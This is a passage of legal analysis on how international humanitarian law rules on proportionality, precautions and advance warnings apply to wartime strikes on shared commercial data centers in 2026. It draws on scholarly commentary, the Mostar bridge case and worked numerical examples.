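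The files themselves may still have special protection. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts denied that data is an object, but they agreed on a separate rule that protects data forming an integral part of a medical unit's operations or administration. This should cover the records that doctors need to treat current patients, such as allergies, scans and drug doses. It would not cover an old marketing database. Because the rule is meant to keep medical care going, it should apply whether the hospital stores the records on its own servers or rents space from a cloud provider such as Amazon.

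In practice, this protects medical data much better against hacking than against bombing. An attacker that deletes patient records to cripple a hospital violates the special protection, wherever the records are stored. But if it bombs a shared data center because an army's targeting software runs there, it is not aiming at the records, so their loss is incidental and the attacker must count it when judging proportionality. Moffet and Travers give hospitals' reliance on stored patient data as one reason an attack on a shared center is hard to justify.

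The harm to a hospital's patients depends on what staff can do without its files. A hospital with printed drug charts and a recent copy of its files elsewhere may only have to postpone some operations, but one that has lost both its records and its laboratory system may give a patient the wrong drug. Similarly, a glucose monitor user who knows the service is down can test with a drop of blood, but one who relies on an alarm at night may sleep through a dangerous fall in blood sugar. The monitoring company is probably not a medical unit, but harm to its users still counts as injury to civilians.

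### Banks and payments

Banks have no special protection like that of hospitals. Lost profits, late fees and canceled orders are economic losses, which are not on the treaty's list. A payment outage therefore counts mainly for the harm it does to people it leaves unable to pay.

A customer whose app fails for an afternoon can usually wait, borrow or use cash. An outage becomes dangerous when people run out of food, medicine or cash before it ends and have no other way to pay. On October 11, three days after the first strike on its data centers, Yandex said that customers' funds were safe but could not say when everything would work again. This was a nuisance for customers with savings elsewhere, but the user who complained of having no money for food was closer to physical harm. That single complaint does not show that hunger was widespread.

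People who could reach an open branch in Abu Dhabi had an alternative, but the branches were less help to a worker's family abroad that was waiting for a transfer. The number of banks that fail together also matters, because customers can switch to another bank only if it is not on the same damaged cloud.

Losing a bank's records can harm its customers for longer than losing its connection. If a small lender kept its only list of deposits at the site, its customers may have trouble proving what they own long after the payment system is running again. The destruction of that list counts by itself on the broad view of data, but on the narrow view it counts only if it leads to physical harm, even if thousands of people have lost their savings.

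### What an attacker can foresee

Lawyers call the indirect harm from an attack a reverberating effect. For example, an explosion at a data center might disable a server, leaving a hospital without its records and leading to a patient's death. In *Strengthening the protection of civilian infrastructure in armed conflict*, Morais Figueiredo (2026) reports a growing consensus that attackers must count reasonably foreseeable effects of this kind, even if nobody can predict their exact scale. She acknowledges that interpretations may differ and that state practice is not entirely transparent or consistent.

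A rule that ignored indirect effects would be hard to defend, because damage to a water plant can cause an outbreak of disease that kills more people than the bomb did. However, only indirect effects that are foreseeable count, because otherwise the attacker would be answerable for every later misfortune, including those that depend on other people's decisions.

Moffet and Travers list transport, electricity, water supply and desalination among the public services that may run on software in a data center. They suggest that a strike might also violate the separate ban on attacking objects indispensable to civilians' survival. That ban seems unlikely to cover a shared building with hundreds of other uses, since its traditional examples are food, livestock and water. But if the attacker can foresee that a city will lose its drinking water, the resulting illness and deaths count as incidental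 harm whether or not the ban applies.

The same two authors warn that a strike can cut humanitarian agencies off from the cloud services they use for logistics. They cite the World Health Organization's hub in Dubai, which had to suspend work in March with tens of millions in medical supplies stranded. By their account, the hub stopped because airspace and sea lanes were closed, so the case shows how many people depend on such a hub but not how a data center outage would affect it.

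Harm is especially hard to foresee in a shared cloud because an attacker usually can't see who the tenants are. A commander may have no way of learning that a glucose monitoring company rents servers in Sasovo, so it would be unreasonable to blame the commander for failing to predict that company's outage. The commander can much more easily predict that a large commercial cloud site will have some customers in banking, health and government. The attacker should estimate harm from the kinds of customer such a site normally has, and adjust the estimate if it learns more.

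If only the civilian losses an attacker knew about counted, an attacker could avoid counting any by learning nothing about the data center's tenants. Morais Figueiredo argues that the law does not allow this, because attackers must obtain enough information to assess the expected damage and its repercussions. The more civilian damage an attack is likely to cause, the more effort they should put into gathering that information.

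What an attacker can foresee also changes with experience. Moffet and Travers recall that a 2021 fire at a data center in Strasbourg took down more than 3.6 million web pages, so there was some warning even before the war. After the Gulf outages of March 2026, every government had seen a strike on a few buildings interrupt banking across a region. Ukraine had newer evidence from its own campaign by the time its drones hit the Yandex site in Vladimir on October 11, because the strike on Sasovo three days earlier had disrupted Yandex's services and other companies' websites.

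Earlier strikes can also make the next one more harmful to civilians, because the spare capacity that protected them before may be gone. The attacker should count the additional harm it expects from the new strike, given the damage already done.

A few effects are probably still too remote to count. If a Russian firm loses an order because of the outage and cuts its staff, and a former employee without medical insurance falls ill a year later, too many other causes lie between the strike and the illness. The loss of a hospital's records can lead to a patient's death much more directly.

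### Fire, smoke and pollution

A burning data center can hurt people who have never used its services. Large sites keep many batteries and fuel for backup generators. The batteries are often lithium-ion, which can release toxic gases when they burn and reignite after firefighters put them out. The University of Waterloo announced research in July 2026 into this hazard, which also exists in peacetime (Environmental News Network, *Hidden Risks in AI Data Centres Spark New Battery Safety Research*).

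Little information exists about the pollution from the wartime fires. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by October 17. It finds that press coverage has focused on lost services rather than on what people nearby may have breathed. Data centers are often in populated areas, and one photograph from the Yandex strikes shows smoke rising behind apartment blocks.

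Firefighting can add to the damage. At one of the Amazon sites in the UAE, fire crews cut the power and shut down the generators while containing the fire, and Amazon later reported water damage from firefighting. Water from a burned building can also carry fuel and metals into drains or soil, though this does not appear in any of the accounts of the Gulf strikes.

The law is simpler for smoke injuries than for outages. A neighbor injured by smoke is an injured civilian on every view, and the attacker can foresee the injury without a list of tenants. A map shows how close the nearest homes are. The attacker usually can't know how much fuel or how many batteries are on site, but it can expect any large data center to have some of both.

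Damage to soil, water or wildlife also counts, because the ICRC's study of customary law treats the natural environment as civilian unless part of it becomes a military objective. Additional Protocol I separately bans methods of warfare that would cause environmental damage that is at once widespread, long-term and severe. A fire at one data center would almost never meet all three conditions, so the proportionality rule will nearly always govern its pollution. An attacker has very little data for estimating that pollution, since researchers have only begun to examine the fires of 2026.

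## When is the civilian harm too great for the military gain?

The proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Nobody disputes the rule itself, but all its key concepts are controversial, according to *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's account of a 2016 meeting of experts in Quebec.

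### How the comparison works

Both the harm and the gain are judged by what the attacker should have expected from the information reasonably available before the strike. Australia, Canada, Germany and several other states made declarations to this effect when they joined the Protocol. The permanent loss of some Yandex customers' data therefore does not by itself show that Ukraine should have expected it. Likewise, if an attacker expects a strike to kill fifty civilians for a trivial gain, the attack is unlawful even if the building turns out to be empty.

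The treaty does not define "concrete" or "direct". In their March article for Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt describe military advantage as hindering the enemy's operations or enhancing one's own. Shutting down the enemy's drone guidance software for a night would be a fairly clear example. A general hope that losing a data center will one day weaken the enemy is not concrete.

In 2024 the ICRC warned that some states define military advantage with "increasing generosity" while leaving long-term indirect effects out of their assessment of civilian harm. An attacker assessing a strike on a data center could, for example, count the months that the enemy's army would need to replace its chips, but only the first day of a hospital's outage.

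The law sets no fixed ratio between civilian harm and military gain. No treaty specifies, for example, how many hours of enemy delay would justify the death of one technician. An Israeli military manual quoted by Gisel says there is "no set formula" for the comparison, and a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia described it as one between "unlike quantities and values". Because harm is judged relative to the gain, even a single death may be excessive in an attack that achieves very little, and severe harm may be lawful if the gain is great enough.

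An attacker must consider more than the number of damaged objects when measuring the harm. Morais Figueiredo argues that the attacker should give special consideration to the objects whose loss would affect civilians most severely, and take into account the condition of the infrastructure before the attack. Losing hospital records will probably do more harm in a city whose hospitals are already short of staff and electricity than in one whose hospitals are working normally.

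The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol says that the interests of civilians should prevail in close cases, where there is reason to hesitate. But attackers may disagree about which cases are close.

### Whose judgment counts

The usual standard is what a reasonable military commander would have decided with the same information. A commander's sincere belief that the harm was acceptable is not enough if no reasonable commander would have shared it.

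Mark Lattimer, who heads the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, thinks this standard is weakening. His *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Articles of War, 2026) describes a shift in Israeli and some American practice towards finding a violation only where there is proof of individual intent. This would make it much easier for a state to avoid responsibility for an attack that no reasonable commander would have ordered.

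Intent matters when a court tries an individual. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a person commits a war crime by intentionally launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. A strike can therefore break the proportionality rule without anyone being guilty of that crime.

Outsiders rarely know what the commander knew. Israel has argued that states don't have to disclose their intelligence about a strike, and that the UN human rights office could not reach sound legal conclusions about Gaza without it. Judges have sometimes drawn conclusions from the results of attacks. In the case of General Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that certain apparently disproportionate attacks could suggest that the attacker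 was aiming at civilians. This inference is stronger for a long series of attacks than for a single strike on a data center. Klonowska and Schmitt thought it impossible to judge the Amazon strikes definitively from public information, even assuming the sites were lawful targets.

### Shared buildings

Suppose an army uses a fifth of the servers in a commercial building. Lawyers agree that the attacker must count expected deaths among the civilian staff and damage to neighboring buildings, but disagree about whether it must also count damage to the other four-fifths of the servers.

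Under the whole-object view, an attacker need not count damage to the civilian parts of a building that is a military objective. The US *Law of War Manual* says that "objects that contain military objectives are military objectives", and the proportionality rule protects only civilians and civilian objects. Israel took the same view of the Jalaa tower in Gaza, a 12-story building with apartments and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israel said that Hamas occupied several floors, warned the occupants an hour in advance and destroyed the whole tower on May 15, 2021. It did not consider the civilian offices part of the harm it had to weigh. Klonowska and Schmitt explain that this view would allow an attack on a data center regardless of the damage to servers that store only civilian data.

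Some of the states that hold this view soften it in practice. Denmark's 2020 manual excludes the civilian share of a building from the comparison if the building is "effectively indivisible", but sets a policy of counting that share when it is particularly important to protected people. A hospital's record system would surely qualify. Israel accepts that damage to civilian property inside a building, such as furniture, counts as civilian harm.

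It is not obvious whether a server is more like furniture or a wall. Klonowska and Schmitt treat servers as part of the military objective because they are probably fixed to the building and networked. A bank that rents floor space and brings in its own servers could reasonably argue that they are more like furniture.

The ICRC takes the component view. It agrees that the whole building is a military objective, but holds that the attacker must still consider the effect on its civilian parts and uses. Otherwise, a fairly minor military use would mean that harm to the civilian part didn't count, however important that part was. In a data center, the attacker would have to count damage to any servers it could identify as purely civilian. If data is an object, the attacker would have to count the lost data too.

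Schmitt criticizes both views in *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021). The main objection to the component view is that it conflicts with the text of the rule. The rule refers to damage to "civilian objects", which the Protocol defines as all objects that are not military objectives, so a building cannot be both. Schmitt also fears that the component view would encourage armies to move into large civilian buildings, where harm to the civilian part might make an attack unlawful.

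The textual objection is strong, at least for damage to the building itself. The worry about incentives is less convincing, because the whole-object view also creates a bad incentive by giving an attacker little legal reason to spare the civilian part of a building. Schmitt admits that this view can permit attacks whose real effect on civilians far outweighs the military need. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue in the Yale Law Journal that decades of attacks on dual-use objects have already blurred the line between military and civilian targets and put civilians at great risk. The component view would produce more sensible results for data centers, but the treaty's wording supports a government that rejects it.

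Both views require the attacker to count foreseeable deaths, injuries and damage outside the building, so they disagree more about the machines than about outages.

Under Schmitt's own minority approach, the rest of a building stays civilian if the attacker can hit the military part alone, and destroying the entire building would then be an indiscriminate attack. If the attacker cannot hit that part separately, the whole building is the target and damage to its civilian parts does not count as civilian harm. No state was known to have adopted the proposal when Schmitt published it in 2021.

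Critics say this would impose stricter rules on advanced armed forces than on others. Schmitt replies that the law already takes an attacker's abilities into account. For example, an army may not bomb a whole city district to destroy several separate targets if it can hit them individually. That is a fair answer, but the result is still uncomfortable for a bank that rents servers, because whether its machines counted as civilian would depend on the precision of the enemy's weapons.

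### Campuses, locked rooms and moving workloads

When a campus has separate server halls, expected damage to the halls without military use generally counts in full as civilian harm under all three approaches. A covered walkway or tunnel between the buildings would not normally change this.

Under the whole-object view, the proportionality assessment therefore depends heavily on how servers are divided among buildings. An army might rent 2,500 of a company's 10,000 servers. If all 10,000 are in one building, harm to the 7,500 civilian servers does not count. If they are split equally among four buildings and the army's servers fill one, harm to the other 7,500 counts in full, although losing them would seem to affect civilians in much the same way in both cases.

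Schmitt's approach is meant for cases like a locked military room inside a larger building. An attacker that knows where the room is and has a small enough weapon would have to treat the rest of the building as civilian. In practice, an attacker using explosives may rarely be able to limit the damage to that room. Klonowska and Schmitt think a physical attack is unlikely to damage one server without affecting others in the same building, especially because of fire. The attacks of 2026 support this view, since fire damaged sites in the UAE and Russia.

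Cloud computing also allows military work to move between physical servers. In *Vilken server får jag bekämpa?*, Sävland (2026), a captain in the Swedish army, imagines a brigade in the far north of Scandinavia that has traced part of the enemy's targeting system to a commercial cloud whose servers also run civilian services. Sävland asks whether the brigade's target is one server, several or the whole data center.

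Under the whole-object view, the whole building is a military objective as long as the military work stays there. The component view is harder to apply. A server that processes bank payments at noon and drone images an hour later is not purely civilian, so the attacker might not count damage to it as civilian harm. But the ICRC's version also covers an object's civilian use, so the loss of the payment service would still count. Schmitt's approach would not help, because there is no fixed military part to strike.

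Moffet and Travers take a stricter view and find almost any attack on a shared data center hard to justify. Their view is persuasive if the center runs a city's water supply, but less so if the civilian customers are game companies that have copies of everything elsewhere.

### The Mostar bridge

The ICRC supports the component view with the case of the centuries-old bridge in Mostar. On November 8, 1993, a tank belonging to the Croatian Defence Council (HVO), the Bosnian Croat army, fired at the bridge all day, and it collapsed the next morning. Civilians had been using the bridge, and the mainly Muslim army of Bosnia and Herzegovina had been moving troops, food and equipment across it.

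*ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Prlić et al*, a case study by Tribess in the ICRC's casebook, reproduces the main parts of the judgments. In 2013 the ICTY's trial judges found that the bridge was a military target because destroying it cut off nearly all of the Bosnian army's supplies across the river. But they also found that its destruction almost completely isolated the people of a Muslim enclave on the right bank, who could no longer get food and medical supplies, and had a "very significant psychological impact" on the city's Muslims. A majority of the judges held that this harm was disproportionate and that destroying the bridge was a war crime.

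The presiding judge, Jean-Claude Antonetti, disagreed. Antonetti wrote that if the bridge was a military objective, it simply had to be destroyed, and "there is no such thing as proportionate destruction". Antonetti overlooked the purpose of the comparison, which is to judge whether the harm to the people who depend on the bridge is too great for the military gain, not how much of the bridge may be destroyed.

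The majority's reasoning was thin, however. *Was the destruction of Old Mostar Bridge a war crime?*, a JusticeInfo article, points out that the judgment devotes 80 paragraphs to the bridge without explaining how the judges weighed the harm against the advantage. One of the defendants, Bruno Stojić, made a similar complaint on appeal. He also argued that the judges had never connected the isolation and distress with any tangible injuries, and that they had taken into account the isolation that followed the HVO's destruction of a second, makeshift bridge a few days later. The prosecution replied that the isolation began immediately and that the HVO could have anticipated the loss of the second bridge.

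The Appeals Chamber did not resolve these arguments. It reversed the finding because one element of the crime of "wanton destruction" was missing (ICTY 2017). That crime requires large-scale destruction of property that military necessity does not justify. The majority reasoned that the bridge was a military target, so destroying it offered a definite military advantage and could not be wanton in itself. The trial judges had not found that the attack destroyed any other property.

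Judge Fausto Pocar dissented, arguing that a disproportionate attack is always unlawful, so military necessity cannot justify it. This is hard to fault as a statement of IHL. The proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military targets, so a target's military status cannot show that an attack on it was proportionate. But the majority was deciding on the elements of one crime. It did not itself weigh the civilian harm in Mostar against the military gain, or hold that the harm was proportionate.

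Schmitt argues in Articles of War that the case does not support the component view. The army used the entire bridge, so the judges were counting the effects on people who lost their supplies, not damage to a separate civilian part. Those effects may amount to injury on any view. Schmitt's argument seems right for buildings with separate parts. The case is closer to the other half of the ICRC's position, on the civilian use of an object such as a bridge, but hunger and illness would have counted even without that position.

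For data centers, the case gives some support for counting harm to people who lose essential services when an attacker destroys a lawful target, but almost no guidance on how much harm is too much. The makeshift bridge was similar to a backup site. The expected harm from losing the first bridge depended on whether the second would survive, and the HVO was in a good position to know what it planned to do next.

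### An example with numbers

Suppose an army shares a data center of 10,000 servers with many civilian customers and uses 2,000 of the servers to choose artillery targets from drone video. The attacker expects the army to need six hours to get its backup copy of the software running at another site. The attacker's troops also need six hours to cross a river within range of the army's guns, and they can cross by day or by night.

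The building has 60 civilian staff by day and four at night. The attacker expects a strike to kill about half of the people inside. Nobody lives nearby. Eight hospitals keep their patient records there. They need two hours to switch to a backup and have enough printed charts for a day. The other civilian customers have copies of their data elsewhere.

If the attacker strikes at night, it should expect about two civilian deaths. It has no reason to expect harm to patients, because the charts will last much longer than the outage. Under the whole-object view, it compares the two deaths with the benefit of disrupting the enemy's artillery during the crossing. A reasonable commander could probably conclude that the harm is not excessive. Under the component view, the attacker must also count the 8,000 civilian servers and the interruption of civilian services. The strike is probably still lawful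 because the customers have copies, but it is harder to justify.

The table changes one fact at a time and holds the others constant. The law has no formula for weighing civilian harm against military gain, so the results are judgments, and a reasonable commander might disagree with some of them.

| Fact changed | Expected harm and gain | Whole-object view | Component view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 deaths; 6 hours' delay | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, but closer |
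| Army uses 200 servers | Same deaths and delay; 1,800 more civilian servers lost | No change | Slightly harder to justify |
| Army's copy starts in 5 minutes | 2 deaths; almost no delay | Probably excessive | Probably excessive |
| Strike is at noon | 30 deaths; 6 hours' delay | Doubtful | More doubtful |
| Hospitals need 4 days to switch | 2 staff and perhaps 20 patients die; 6 hours' delay | Doubtful | More doubtful |
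| Building has the only copy of the national pension records | 2 deaths and loss of the records; 6 hours' delay | No change unless people come to physical harm | Possibly excessive |
| Army's servers are in a separate building | At most 2 deaths; civilian servers survive; 6 hours' delay | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |

The military gain from a strike depends little on the army's share of the servers. If that share were 2 percent instead of 20, the gain would be the same, because the strike would still stop the targeting software for six hours. A few servers that run an air defense system may be worth more to an army than thousands that store old reports.

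The time of day matters much more, since a strike at noon would kill about 15 times as many staff as one at night. Schmitt noted in a July Just Security article on the Wildberries warehouses that the presence of a night shift does not protect a military objective from attack, but that an attacker may rightly choose the early morning because fewer people are there. In the example, an attacker that struck at noon when it could just as easily have waited until night would also violate its duty to take precautions.

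If the hospitals need four days to switch, their printed charts will cover only the first day, and they will have no reliable records for the other three. The figure of 20 deaths is invented, and a real attacker would find such a number very hard to estimate. But under both views, the attacker would still have to count the patient deaths it could foresee.

The disagreement is clearest over the pension records. Their loss can count heavily under the component view, especially if the attacker's government accepts that data is an object.

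### How backups change the comparison

An attack on a data center can bring less military gain if the army has backups, and do less civilian harm if the hospitals have them. Klonowska and Schmitt hold that a site can be a lawful target even if the army has copies elsewhere, but they still count those copies when weighing gain against harm, because the attack may then bring only a minimal advantage.

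The attacker needs to estimate how long the strike will stop the enemy's work and what that delay is worth at the time. In the example, a six-hour delay is valuable because the attacker's troops are crossing a river. If the attacker postponed the crossing by a week, the same strike would cause the same delay and kill the same two people, but the gain would be far smaller and the harm could become excessive.

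An attacker may plan to destroy the army's backup site on the same night. Together, the two strikes could stop the targeting software for weeks, which neither could do alone. It seems reasonable to count that larger gain if the attacker has a realistic plan to hit both sites, but the attacker must then also count the civilian harm from both strikes. If the second site also holds the hospitals' backup, the hospitals can no longer switch to it in two hours, and the attacker has to expect patients to die.

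## What must an attacker check first, and must it give a warning?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions an attacker must take to spare civilians. They apply even if the target is a military objective and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. An attack on a lawful target can therefore be illegal if the attacker relied on old information, used a needlessly destructive weapon or gave no warning when it could have. In their March article for Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt apply the main duties to Iran as customary law.

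Most of these duties require only what is "feasible". Britain, Canada, Germany and other states declared when they joined the Protocol that this means what is practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. For example, an attacker need not risk a pilot's life to get a slightly clearer photograph. But Quéguiner argues in the ICRC's journal that the precautions are still clear standards of conduct, and their wording is flexible because some mistakes are inevitable.

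An attacker must take more care when the danger to civilians is greater, according to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*. Ukraine therefore had reason to be especially careful with Russian sites because, as DIESL found, Western sanctions and Russia's own policies have concentrated the country's critical computing in domestic data centers.

### Verifying the target

The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, such as that given to hospitals. Aerial photographs may be enough to verify an ammunition depot, but they reveal little about whose software is running in a shared data center. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cloud company may keep military and civilian data on the same machines, separated only by access controls and virtual partitions.

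An attacker only has to make checks that are feasible, but if real doubt remains afterward, it must still treat the site as civilian.

An attacker should also try to learn which part of the site does the military work. If that work is all in one hall, a smaller attack may be enough.

Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, suggest that technology companies tell potential adversaries that their sites are civilian and explain what harm an attack would cause. An attacker that receives such a statement should take it into account but need not simply believe it, because companies have an incentive to describe their buildings as civilian.

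### Striking a site to find out what it does

Reports differ on how Iran explained its striking of the Amazon sites. In one version, the aim was "to identify" the sites' role in supporting the enemy. In The Intercept's version, it was to "highlight" that role. Hickey and colleagues report a more specific justification, that the US military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

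If Iran really struck the sites to find out what they did, it violated the duty to verify. Bombing a data center to see which military systems fail would use the attack itself as the check, much as soldiers sometimes fire at a hillside to see whether anyone fires back. Discovering a military use afterwards would not make the attack lawful. The attack would probably also reveal little, and Klonowska and Schmitt find it unclear how Iran hoped to learn anything this way.

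If the word was "highlight", Iran was claiming that it already knew what the sites did and wanted to publicize it. The strikes could then be lawful only if Iran had good evidence before it launched the drones. The publicity would not count as a military advantage. The justification that Hickey and colleagues report would be the best of the three if Iran had evidence for it.

The first two versions may differ only in translation. That difference matters less than what Iran had checked before March 1, which nobody outside its government seems to know.

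### Choosing the weapon, the time and the target

An attacker must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians, as far as feasible. Timing is part of this choice. Two of the data centers that Russia struck in September were in Kyiv office buildings, according to Meduza, so an attack during working hours could have killed people who had nothing to do with the computers.

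A cyber operation will sometimes be the less harmful method. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that an attacker might cut off the armed forces' access to their data, or disable particular servers, without hitting the building. They make this point about the component view, but under either view the attacker must try to spare people. If a drone strike would kill two technicians and a feasible cyber operation would achieve the same military result without killing anyone, the attacker should use the cyber operation.

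This depends on three conditions:

- **The attacker must be able to do it in time.** US agencies repeatedly warned, before and after the March strikes, that Iranian state-sponsored hackers were targeting critical infrastructure, as Hickey and colleagues report. Iran therefore had some ability to conduct cyber operations, but this does not show that it could have reached a particular military system in Amazon's cloud.
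- **The military result must be comparable.** Locking an army out of its software for a night may be enough to protect troops crossing a river. It is no substitute for destroying the chips if the attacker needs to reduce the enemy's computing power for months.
- **The civilian harm must be smaller.** Malicious software can spread to other customers, and deleting a hospital's only records may do more damage than a small fire.

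A limited strike has to meet the same conditions. Klonowska and Schmitt write that an attacker applying the component view would have to hit only the area with the military servers if it could do so without destroying the whole center. This will rarely be possible inside a shared building because of the risk of fire.

When an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar advantage, it must choose the one it can attack with the least danger to civilians. Suppose an army runs the same planning software at a military-only data center and at a commercial one that also serves many banks. If destroying either would disrupt the army's planning equally, the attacker must choose the military site.

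The rule applies only when a choice between targets is possible. Microsoft reserves some groups of data centers for the Pentagon, but these are inside the United States, where Iran could not easily have attacked them. If a shared site in the Gulf had been the only site doing the military work that Iran could reach, the rule would not have required Iran to choose another target.

### Calling off the attack

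If an attacker learns that its target is civilian after all, or that the strike would do excessive harm to civilians, it has to call the strike off or put it on hold. The facts about a data center can change between the decision and the strike. After Datagroup's center in Kyiv was damaged, backup sites took over its work. If Russia had already planned to hit one of those sites, it would have needed a new estimate of the civilian harm to account for the added work.

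If an attacker learns an hour before launch that the enemy has moved its targeting software out of the data center and has no plan to move it back, the attacker must call off the strike. An attacker whose drones cannot turn back should make its last check as close to launch as it can.

### Which attacks require a warning

Under Article 57(2)(c), an attacker must give "effective advance warning" of attacks that "may affect the civilian population", unless circumstances do not permit it. *Warning Civilians Prior to Attack under International Law* (Sharvit Baruch and Neuman, 2011) traces the duty back to the 19th century. The Hague Regulations of 1907 required commanders to do all they could to warn the authorities before a bombardment, except in a surprise assault. Air forces often gave no warning in the Second World War, and by 1971 most of the experts advising the ICRC thought the rule had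 fallen into disuse. In 1977 the conference that negotiated the Protocol adopted the present wording by 90 votes to none, with four abstentions.

Sharvit Baruch and Neuman accept that the duty is customary, which means it also binds states that are not party to the Protocol. Both have served as officers in the Israeli military and defend its practice against UN criticism, but their account of the duty draws on the military manuals of many countries.

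Large data centers usually have some staff even at night. A strike on a building with people inside may kill them, so it clearly calls for a warning if circumstances permit. It is less clear whether an attack that mainly causes outages "may affect the civilian population". The answer affects whether the attacker must give a warning before striking an empty site, and determines whether it must warn customers as well as staff and neighbors.

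The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare requires a warning only for attacks that may kill or injure civilians. Its commentary excludes "mere inconveniences" such as electrical blackouts. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman think this matches what states do, since they found no examples of warnings before attacks that only inconvenienced people. They concede that the word "affect" in Additional Protocol I's warning rule is very broad and could arguably cover property damage or even non-physical harm.

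The best guide to whether an outage calls for a warning is probably the purpose of the rule, which the ICRC's commentary describes as giving civilians "the chance to protect themselves". A hospital that expects an outage can print its drug charts and postpone operations. If the attacker can foresee that patients may die without these preparations, the outage calls for a warning even on the Harvard manual's reading. An outage that only stops people from ordering taxis does not call for one.

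An outage can also endanger people by cutting off warnings of other attacks. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had struck major data centers to interrupt information about approaching missiles and drones. The Ukrainian news site Racurs dates those strikes to August 23, weeks before the first attacks that other outlets describe, so the date may be wrong. Sybiha's statement also does not prove Russia's aim. But an attacker who expects a strike to silence air-raid alerts should foresee that some people will not take shelter in time.

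### What makes a warning effective

Sharvit Baruch and Neuman assess a warning by its timing, recipients, content and method of delivery. They judge it by what the attacker could expect at the time, so a warning may meet the legal standard even if people ignore it.

Past warnings have varied widely. In the Second World War, American forces gave 90 minutes' notice before attacking the Skoda arms works in Czechoslovakia. During the Korean War, the United Nations Command told North Korean civilians to leave areas with military targets, and named railroads, bridges and power plants among those targets. It kept the warnings general so that air defenses would not know where to expect the next attack. In Iraq, coalition forces warned repair workers of coming attacks on the communications links they were fixing.

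A warning can also come too early. NATO bombed the state television building in Belgrade on April 23, 1999, eleven days after Yugoslav authorities had apparently received a warning. Employees had left the building but returned because they believed the danger had passed. The committee that reviewed the bombing for the ICTY's prosecutor suggested that the warning may have been sufficient in the circumstances. That assessment seems generous, since the warning did not help the people who were inside that night.

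Cloud customers are hard for an attacker to warn directly. DIESL's data suggest that organizations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova use Yandex for email and the system that directs internet users to websites. Leaflets dropped near a Russian data center would not reach them. But a cloud company can contact all its customers at once, as Amazon did after the March strikes, even if the attacker doesn't know who they are. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman accept a warning to the authorities if the authorities can pass it on effectively, and the same reasoning should apply to warnings to a cloud company.

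A data center's staff may need a separate warning. In a passage that Sharvit Baruch and Neuman quote, Quéguiner argues that a country cannot simply shut down a public service because the enemy has declared it a target. People will keep working there, so in his view the attacker must give them a more precise warning as early as possible. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman are more cautious, but agree that such a facility might need a second warning. A data center that supports hospitals and banks fits Quéguiner's description well.

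### When a warning would help the army escape

An attacker may omit a warning if it would seriously compromise the attack, endanger the attacking forces or take time the attacker does not have. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman do not think the convenience of surprise is a sufficient reason. Their main example is Israel's opening strike in the 2006 Lebanon war, which targeted long-range rockets that Hezbollah kept mostly in residential buildings. Israel expected many civilian casualties but gave no warning, because Hezbollah could have moved the rockets to places Israel did not know about.

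Data are much easier to move than rockets. A warning that lets a hospital copy its records also lets an army copy its satellite images, and an attacker can hardly warn all the civilian customers without the army finding out. Chips are harder to move than data. Yandex took up to 18 days to move its supercomputers out of Sasovo, so an hour's notice would not have saved them from a strike. An attacker that wants to destroy computing power therefore has less reason to strike without warning than one that wants to destroy data.

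The time between the warning and the strike matters too. In the earlier example of a shared data center, the army needs six hours to start its backup software, the hospitals need two hours to switch to theirs, and four people work at night. The table assumes that everyone starts acting as soon as the warning arrives and that the strike still succeeds.

| Notice before a night strike | Staff | Hospitals' systems | Army's software |
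|---|---|---|---|
| None | About two die | Down for 2 hours | Down for 6 hours |
| 10 minutes | All can leave | Down for 1 hour 50 minutes | Down for 5 hours 50 minutes |
| 2 hours | All can leave | No interruption | Down for 4 hours |
| 6 hours | All can leave | No interruption | No interruption |

Ten minutes' warning could save the staff and would shorten the delay the attacker wants to cause by only ten minutes. If the attacker is using drones, it also has no aircrew to protect. It could hardly claim that circumstances do not permit a warning, unless the enemy could use the time to shoot down its drones or save irreplaceable intelligence.

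Two hours' notice is harder to require because the attacker's troops need six hours to cross the river and would be exposed to accurate artillery fire for the last two. If the hospitals needed four days to switch, a warning long enough to help them would let the army avoid the strike's effects completely. The attacker could then omit the long warning, but would still have to count expected patient deaths when judging proportionality.

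Israel has given warnings as short as about ten minutes. By its own account, it telephoned residents before bombing a Hamas weapons store in Gaza on January 1, 2009, then fired warning shots 13 and nine minutes before the strike. A group of people left, but a senior Hamas member and his family stayed and were killed. Civilians who stay after a warning keep their protection, so an attacker that knows they are there must still count them in the expected civilian harm.

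A general warning weeks in advance may suit data centers better. An attacker could announce that it will strike commercial sites that do military computing, without naming them. Banks and hospitals could then copy their data elsewhere. The defending army could do the same, but it would not know which of its sites the attacker had discovered. US military manuals allow warnings that give no time or place. But customers who do not know they share a building with the army may not realize that the warning concerns them.

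### Iran's lists of companies

Iran's Revolutionary Guards and media close to them published three lists in March 2026. All three came after the strikes of March 1, so none could have served as a warning to anyone at the two Amazon sites in the UAE.

| Date | List | Places named | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 11 | About 30 sites linked to technology companies | Yes | None reported |
| March 14 | US investment and consulting firms | Office addresses | None |
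| March 31 | 18 companies, mostly in technology | None reported | From 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1 |

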